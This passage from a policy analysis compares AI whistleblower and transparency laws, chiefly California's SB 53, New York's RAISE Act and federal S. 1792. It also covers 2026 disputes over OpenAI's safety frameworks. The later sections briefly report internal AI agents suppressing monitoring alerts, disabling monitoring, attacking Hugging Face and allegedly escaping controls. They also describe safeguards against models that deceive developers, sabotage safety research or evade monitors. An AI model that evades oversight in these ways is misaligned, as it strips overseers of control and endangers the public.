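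The ban would therefore have fixed only part of the problem with OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024. OpenAI could not have used the agreements to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, but it could still have forbidden her to criticise the company in public, which was what they were mainly about. It's also unclear whether she would still be covered after leaving, because SB 53 doesn't mention former employees.

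S. 1792 does cover them, and it would make any agreement to give up its protections unenforceable. SB 53 is stricter about contracts, because it forbids a company even to write one that prevents a protected report. Gitau and colleagues think this difference matters because many employees will assume the contract is binding and never ask a lawyer.

Only the European Directive protects some disclosures to the public. An employee can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted within the time allowed, usually three months. She can also go public if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public, or has good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt similar conditions. This carries a real risk, because an employee who posted evidence that a model can help make a nerve agent might also alert people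 who want to make one. But a law could protect a warning without protecting the publication of every technical detail.

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summary of them must not compromise the employees' confidentiality. Both rules cover only reports that covered employees make under SB 53. If the product engineer reports a violation under section 1102.5, SB 53's exemption doesn't apply to her report, although ordinary exemptions for investigations might. The state also doesn't have to include her report in the summary, so the official count could leave out reports from most of the workforce.

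Officials may not be able to do much about a reported danger that breaks no law. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The evaluator could report the danger properly and keep her job, and the company could still release the model.

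### Reporting inside the company

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI thinks employees outside the safety team can most likely use the channel to report violations too.

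The directors may hear about a problem too late to stop a release. If an evaluator files a report on 10 January and the company releases the model on 1 February, the company could wait until the end of March to show the report to its board. It can share the report sooner, and a sensible company would, but the legal minimum is better suited to problems that develop slowly than to an imminent release.

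Anonymity may also be hard to keep. In a team of six evaluators, a detailed report about a particular test might reveal its author to everyone who worked on it. An employee can use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she meets the stricter standard of reasonable cause. LawAI warns that an employee with an honest but weakly supported worry could properly use the channel, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

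Companies must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either post a notice at work and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or write to every covered employee each year and get an acknowledgement. Staff may also learn from the annual letter whether the company thinks they are covered.

### Proving retaliation

A company that fires a whistleblower rarely admits why. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her raising child-safety concerns and objecting to a product launch. The company said that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

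SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Suppose a company lays off 30 people, including an evaluator who reported a danger the month before. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, even if it wasn't the main one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have laid her off anyway for legitimate reasons. It might be able to do that with a layoff list drawn up before her report, but probably not with a vague memory of poor performance.

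Section 1102.5 works similarly. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to California employment law, reports that the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 which framework applies to the section. S. 1792 would adopt a similar test from aviation law. But these rules help only people whose reports the law protects. The OpenAI executive's child safety concerns probably did not involve a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's clause might not have applied to her.

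A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Gitau and colleagues criticise S. 1792 for not providing for such orders. The criticism may be a little too strong, because the aviation procedures that the bill borrows allow the Labor Department to order preliminary reinstatement. But an employee would need the department to act first, and could go to court herself only if it had not decided within 180 days.

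One advantage of S. 1792 over SB 53 is that it would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration. SB 53 has no rule on arbitration, so a company might be able to keep the dispute, and the dangerous model behind it, out of public view.

### What a whistleblower can recover

Lawyers disagree about what compensation employees can recover for retaliation under California's SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises companies that covered employees can sue over retaliation, and LawAI expects them to be entitled to damages. But Bloomberg Government says that SB 53, unlike other California whistleblower laws, doesn't expressly let them recover for lost income or emotional distress.

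The text supports the objection, since it mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages. But it preserves every remedy available under other state laws, so an employee who reported a violation could claim damages under section 1102.5. An employee who reported only a danger is less secure and might have to argue that the company dismissed her in violation of public policy, a separate claim that might succeed under Gantt.

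The penalties for retaliation are too small to deter a large developer. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million don't apply to retaliation. Section 1102.5 sets a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, $10,000 is about 0.002% of annual revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or about $5 million for the same company.

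Many AI employees worry most about losing their equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Employees who are fired normally lose their unvested equity. A company may also threaten their vested equity, as OpenAI's former staff discovered in 2024.

A hypothetical employee earns $280,000 a year in cash, roughly half of that median, and holds $2 million in equity, half of it vested. The company fires her for making a protected report, and she is out of work for a year.

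| Calculation: what she stands to lose | Amount |
|---|---|
| One year's cash pay | $280,000 |
| Unvested equity, lost on dismissal | $1,000,000 |
| Vested equity, if the company cancels it or blocks its sale | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $2,280,000 |

Double back pay under S. 1792 would come to $560,000 if a court counted only her cash salary. That is about a quarter of the total, or 44% if she kept her vested equity. Reinstatement might restore some of the rest, and she could claim the remainder as damages. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows whistleblowers to recover equity, but describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. They want Congress to mention equity expressly so that employees don't have to guess how a court will rule.

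SB 53 does not mention equity as a remedy either. Its provision on share value only prevents a fall in that value from counting towards the $1 billion of damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The Public Press misreads this provision when it suggests that whistleblowers cannot sue over a fall in the value of their shares. A company that cancelled a covered employee's vested shares because of her report would very probably be retaliating.

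Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can force them to leave the country unless they quickly find another sponsor. A remedy two years later isn't much help to someone who has already had to move abroad. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let such whistleblowers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 pays whistleblowers an award. Legal 500 contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which can pay people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of what it collects. California could adopt the same scheme, but fines are capped at $1 million per violation. A 30% share of the maximum fine would be $300,000, and the employee in the calculation would still have lost most of her equity.

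## Why did legislators choose different mixes?

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a whistleblower bill that didn't require companies to publish anything. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, publication was its main requirement and its whistleblower clause protected far fewer people. New York's legislators dropped their whistleblower clause, while the sponsors of S. 1792 in Congress did not include a publication requirement. Some of those involved explained their choices in letters and interviews, but nobody has fully explained the biggest cut to California's whistleblower clause, so part of the answer is inference.

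### A veto and a smaller bill

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training a model, developers would have had to write safety protocols and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and the public could have read redacted copies of their records. If a model caused deaths or damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $50 million, 50 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

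Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when a small one might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he doesn't object to publication or whistleblower protection. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 opponents from the industry side had lobbied against the bill.

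Wiener started again with SB 53. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, the early version contained two of the "less controversial" provisions of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). Republicans, including their leader Brian Jones, voted for it.

The publication duties came after the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts Newsom had appointed after his veto. The report recalled that tobacco companies had hidden their own research on smoking, and argued that AI developers similarly know more than anyone else about their models' risks. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Like the 2024 open letter, it noted that whistleblower laws often don't cover dangerous but legal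 conduct, such as a company breaching its own safety policy.

SB 53 follows the report's advice on what employees can disclose, since it covers some dangers that involve no violation, but not its advice on who should be protected. The Public Press says the experts recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, as Wiener's early drafts mostly did.

The table is based on the committee's analysis and the Public Press's account of the drafts.

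| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, spring 2025 | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Redacted safety records | None | Safety protocols, release reports and risk assessments of internal models | Frameworks and release reports; summaries about internal use go to Cal OES |
| Outside audits | Yes | None | From 2030 | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees, contractors, officers, board members | Same as spring | Covered employees |
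| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 30% of training cost for a repeat offence | None for publication | $10 million | $1 million |

### The amendments of September 2025

Wiener's bill lost most of its stricter provisions in amendments dated 2 to 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and its list of supporters still included the Signals Network, which helps tech-industry whistleblowers. The network later told the Public Press that the narrower clause was "concerning" and that the broadest possible definition of a whistleblower is always the most protective.

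The committee says all the changes were made to address opponents' concerns, but it doesn't identify who asked for which change. When the Public Press asked Wiener, he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI gave the fullest explanation, saying that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the bad publicity and leaked secrets that wider protection might bring. Encode took those worries seriously. Trade secrets are therefore the best-documented reason for the narrower clause, although the evidence is one participant's account.

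Protecting trade secrets isn't a very convincing reason for excluding contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, not to competitors, and contractors who test a model already know its secrets. The companies could fairly reply that a report might lead to a lawsuit that exposes some secrets. But excluding contractors mainly reduces the number of people who can safely report a problem, and some companies may have wanted that regardless of trade secrets.

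Business groups also argued that existing labour law was enough. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for a single industry. They wanted to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. This is a real difficulty, since two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model was safe to release, and no statute would settle the question.

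However, the existing laws they cited don't fill the gap. One is a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions, which would rarely apply to a model that might help a stranger make a weapon. Another is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section covers fraud, not dangers to public health as they claimed. Legislators rejected the argument in part, since SB 53 protects some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, though only those made by covered employees.

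The main objections to publication concerned trade secrets and security. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in a letter quoted by the Senate analysts that detailed release reports could show attackers where a model's safeguards were weak. It thought even describing a redaction might reveal sensitive information. The business groups wanted companies to be able to omit sensitive information without justifying each redaction. Legislators kept the redaction rule, but the committee lists the move to confidential filings for internal models among the concessions to opponents.

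A shortage of officials may have made publication more attractive, though nobody in either analysis gives this as a reason. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its part of the work. Based on self-reported pay, the same money would employ fewer than four engineers at Anthropic. When companies publish their documents, journalists and researchers can do some of the reading at no cost to the state, whereas only officials can read confidential filings.

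### How New York lost its whistleblower clause

New York's legislature probably removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower clause six months before Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote most of the bill. On 12 May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described a section that barred large developers from retaliating against employees. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, and Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found no whistleblower protection in the passed text.

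Other sources give a different impression. In September 2025 the California committee described RAISE as protecting employees and contractors, but it cited an earlier version of the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original law required an annual audit and the amended one doesn't. The May version of the bill did require an audit, but Gluck found no such requirement in the bill that passed, so legislators had probably removed that too before Hochul was involved.

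Legislators may have decided the whistleblower clause was unnecessary. The May version protected reports of a "substantial risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's general labour law already protected reports of much smaller dangers, so the clause would have added little. This is an inference. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors, didn't mention whistleblowers in his statement when the Senate passed the bill.

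In December, Hochul proposed replacing RAISE with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025) reports that Hochul had done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

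New York's final law still had no whistleblower clause. California had put its clause in the Labor Code, separate from the publication rules, so New York could copy those rules without it. The omission looks deliberate, because New York's legislators also cut the sentence about whistleblowers from the findings they copied.

The rewrite removed RAISE's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The sponsors had wanted to define large developers by what they spent on computing, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese companies with little revenue, but the final law uses California's revenue test.

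Governor Hochul weakened the limits on what companies could do but required more disclosure in some ways. The amended law requires a report at each release and filings about internal use, neither of which RAISE required as passed.

The legislators did win some changes. They restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new state office with broader powers than California's agencies. Companies must also describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. In a later edition of the comparison, Gluck suggests that "handle" may make no practical difference. The word might still help a little, because a company can describe its approach to a risk before doing anything about it.

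Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that companies had been urging Hochul to follow SB 53. A company that already complied in California would then have had little extra to do in New York. But lobbying by the local industry doesn't fully explain her proposal. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites sources who said it went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked. Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's original wording.

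Federal pressure may also have played a part. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Two states with nearly the same law are harder to criticise as a patchwork. Axios reported Hochul's proposal on the day he signed, so the order probably didn't prompt it. But the administration's hostility was already clear from its July AI Action Plan, which, as CSIS describes, recommended limiting funding to states with burdensome AI rules. Hochul presented her law as a response to federal inaction.

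### Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors

Anthropic supported SB 53 and, according to the Public Press, gave Wiener's office technical assistance. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed disclosure rules in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It would have preferred a federal law but didn't want to wait for one. The company already published a safety policy and system cards, so complying with SB 53 would take it relatively little extra work, and its competitors would have to do the same. Its arguments match its commercial interests, though that doesn't make them wrong.

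OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and argued for federal rules instead. A year later it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement. It then lobbied Hochul to align RAISE with SB 53. In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the attack. Or it may have objected mostly to having different rules in different places, and could accept stricter ones if they applied to its competitors too.

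The investors' campaign was more hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political group that opposed RAISE. In December 2025 the group ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. According to Axios, the group claimed in them that RAISE would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The jobs claim is hard to reconcile with the amended law, which requires very little from start-ups.

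Encode supported both RAISE and SB 53. Its vice president, Adam Billen, argued in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that legislators had waited too long to deal with social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. Encode was willing to give up some whistleblower protection to get a law passed. Whistleblower groups were less willing, and the National Whistleblower Center was urging Congress to pass a national law.

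### Why both parties could support S. 1792

Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 three days after Whistleblower Network News reported that call. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz co-sponsored it. Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws for decades, including the False Claims Act amendments of 1986, so this kind of bill was familiar to him even though the industry was new.

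Members of both parties had also heard from insiders. In September 2024 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal led a hearing with four witnesses who had held senior positions at Meta, Google or OpenAI. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, described a whistleblower as one person against a rich company and its lawyers. William Saunders explained how OpenAI had used equity to keep departing employees quiet.

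Senators can support the whistleblower bill without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. A senator who thinks the risks are exaggerated can still object to a company firing someone for talking to Congress. The bill sets no safety standards, creates no new agency and borrows its complaint procedure from aviation law. A bill requiring public disclosure is harder to agree on, because legislators have to decide which companies must publish, what they must disclose and whether the bill overrides state laws.

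Not all the sponsors have given these reasons, but other evidence supports them. Jay Obernolte, who wants to suspend state laws on AI development for three years, led the House version with the Democrat Ted Lieu. He evidently sees no conflict between protecting insiders and limiting state regulation. The bill that California's Senate passed unanimously in May 2025 also protected whistleblowers without requiring publication.

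### Can a state force a company to describe its risks?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Courts usually allow a state to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. A law that requires them to express an opinion on a disputed subject normally has to pass a much stricter test.

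*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the most relevant case. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state Attorney General whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

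Confidential filings may not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before the X case, the same court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated the rule as compelled speech even though companies would have given the assessments only to the state, and only when it asked for them.

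SB 53's requirements to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and languages, are probably safe from a compelled-speech challenge. The required summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to one. A developer could argue that the state can't make it publish a disputed prediction, such as whether its model might contribute to 50 deaths. California could answer that test results are facts about a product, and that statements about bioweapons and cyberattacks are very different from political speech. The state's case seems stronger for test results than for a company's reasons for choosing a threshold.

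Another case suggests that judges may see the difference. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but it did not block a law requiring them to report their emissions. The court issued these orders during an appeal, so they don't settle the question.

In December 2025 xAI challenged another California AI transparency law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. A win for California in that case wouldn't guarantee a win in a challenge to SB 53, because what data a company used is a more factual question than how dangerous its model is.

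Whistleblower laws don't raise this free speech problem, because they don't make the company say anything. That is a good reason to prefer them, but there is little sign that it influenced legislators. None of the opposition letters quoted in the two California analyses mentions free speech. SB 53 lets each company describe its own approach instead of answering in the state's terms. This should help the law in court, but legislators could equally have chosen that wording to avoid another veto.

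### Why require what companies already publish?

Several leading companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a legal duty might seem pointless. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a well-known economic argument for leaving publication voluntary. In this argument, customers assume that a silent company has something to hide, so every company except the worst chooses to publish.

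Suppose five companies test their models for safety, and the models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which, and they will pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model scores the average, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 can therefore charge more by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies average only 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the company with 40 also publishes. Only the company with 20 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

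The argument fails if publishing has a large enough downside. Suppose it reveals trade secrets worth as much to each company as 15 points of safety score. The top three companies still publish, because each gains at least 20 points. But the company with a score of 40 would gain only 10 points over the average of 30 for companies that don't publish, so it doesn't publish, and customers can't distinguish it from the company with a score of 20.

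It also fails if customers can't tell whether a company has any results to publish. Suppose a sixth company never tested its model, and customers would expect an untested model to score 60. If only this company and the worst one stay silent, customers will expect each to score 40, the average of 60 and 20. The worst company then does better by staying silent than by publishing its score of 20. This could realistically happen because AI companies choose their own tests.

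Customers may also not be suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no information guessed too generously about what the other side was hiding, and that people with bad results learned to withhold them.

The biggest problem for frontier AI is probably that customers don't bear most of the risk. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares whether the code works. If the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, the victims would probably be strangers, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a competitor's safer model. Even fully informed customers might therefore keep buying from developers that disclose nothing about catastrophic risk.

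California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient across the industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that model cards varied so widely in detail that they could make some models look safer than others when they weren't. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because it requires companies to cover certain topics but lets them choose their tests.

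A legal duty can also stop companies from abandoning a practice they have already adopted. Anthropic told the committee that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, made the same case for RAISE. He said that many companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to, and that he wanted to ensure none had a reason to cut corners.

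They were right to worry. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic itself and other companies had retreated from promises to pause development. SB 53 allowed those retreats but still required every large developer to keep publishing a framework.

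## Who checks whether published statements are true?

SB 53 doesn't require any official to check a safety framework or transparency report before or after the developer publishes it. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public, but someone has to notice the problem first. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI watchdog, twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Both accusations relied mainly on what OpenAI had published.

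### How a promise becomes binding

A large developer that skips a test promised in its framework breaks the law, even if the model is harmless and the company never claimed to have done the test.

Under the text in AGORA, SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule mentions particular documents, so a false claim in a blog post or an interview could violate them.

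A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a test had taken place, but never asked the team, might not meet the second condition. The defence covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework could defend having told the public that it complied, but SB 53 gives it no such defence for failing to comply.

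Promises made outside the framework are harder to enforce. If a company writes in a blog post that it will admit outside testers next year and then changes its mind, the post probably wasn't false when the company published it. The same promise in a framework would bind the company until it changed the framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company make its boldest promises in blog posts.

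Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the Midas Project's complaints are published accusations, not lawsuits. The Attorney General's office has at least been preparing for this kind of work. It planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

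A company could save far more by breaking a promise than the fine would cost it. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI in August as saying that stronger security for testing and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had used since before SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold but couldn't rule it out.

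The Midas Project argued that the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

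OpenAI weakened its position by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card, which it released with the model. The Midas Project replied that a company should clarify an unclear rule before releasing the model the rule covers. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". That doesn't prove the model had long-range autonomy, because a model could work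 on a long coding task under supervision without being able to operate independently.

OpenAI also treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. The company may have had good evidence for treating the two differently, but if so, most of it is internal.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale use of models inside the company.

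### Astra's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The company identifies it as both its framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. The document describes four categories of risk and, for three of them, numbered tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities.

The Midas Project's second complaint is that OpenAI then ignored these tiers. The group alleges at least three violations, involving a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for these releases. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its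 practices fit legal requirements.

Both sides can cite the framework's wording. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it room to leave them out. But it also writes, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

Neither sentence commits OpenAI to publishing the result. But if OpenAI privately assigned tiers to Astra, it should probably have included them in the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires at release. If it assigned none, it would have to explain how it reviewed tiers that didn't exist, or why assigning them wasn't practicable.

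The complaint is much stronger for some risks than for others:

| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | A "Critical" rating for Astra under the Preparedness Framework | Fairly weak; the second tier closely matches the older framework's "High", so readers can roughly translate |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical risks | Also fairly weak for those two risks |
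| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as "exploratory" | No equivalent assessment, according to the Midas Project | Strong |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | No tier | Weak; SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specifically include manipulation |

The dispute over cyber offence is mostly about labels, but a published tier for loss of control would have given readers new information. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its written reasoning. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That doesn't prove that any model had reached the second tier,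 since disabling a monitor is different from reliably evading detection. But if OpenAI had published a tier, readers could have asked why it chose that one.

By December 2026 the state had announced no finding on either of the Midas Project's complaints. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. That presumably includes SB 53, but the department didn't mention the complaints.

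### What outsiders can't find out

An outsider can compare a framework with a system card and notice that something is missing, but usually can't find out what the company did.

| Question | What published documents show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity? | Yes, in the system card | Nothing more needed |
| Did that rating alone trigger the misalignment safeguards? | The wording, which people read differently | A court ruling |
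| Were the safeguards in place? | Very little | An employee who worked on them, or an auditor with access to internal systems |
| Why did OpenAI choose the narrower reading of its rule? | Only its public explanation | Internal messages, which the state could subpoena |
| Did OpenAI privately assign risk tiers to Astra? | None in the system card | An employee or a subpoena |
| Would those tiers have been correct? | Some test results | An evaluator who can test the model |

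Internal messages would matter most for the good-faith defence. If OpenAI's staff had always read the rule narrowly, the company's statement that it complied would look reasonable even if a court rejected that reading. If they had adopted the reading a week before launch because the safeguards weren't ready, the statement would look much less reasonable.

The Midas Project has no power to demand these messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, however, reports that in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group and Encode, seeking the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and denied targeting supporters of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, suggested that the company might have wanted to overwhelm his group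 with paperwork. Whatever OpenAI's reason, the risk of a subpoena might discourage small organisations from reading frameworks in the public interest.

The state can demand documents but may not get them quickly. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the company had not answered the state's detailed questions when the state sued on 16 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI sent mainly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that it is engaging constructively with the Attorney General's office.

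Subpoenas can also expose employees who raised concerns internally. Alabama's Attorney General has asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names could lead investigators to people who know whether the company kept its promises. But some of those people may have spoken up internally because they expected nobody outside the company to learn who they were.

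### The state sued under an older law

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in California's lawsuit, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It doesn't mention a claim under SB 53, and neither do the Associated Press and CBS News accounts or Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. However, a breach of SB 53 might also count as an unlawful business practice.

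Part of the case still concerns whether OpenAI's public statements were true. According to CBS News, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegation.

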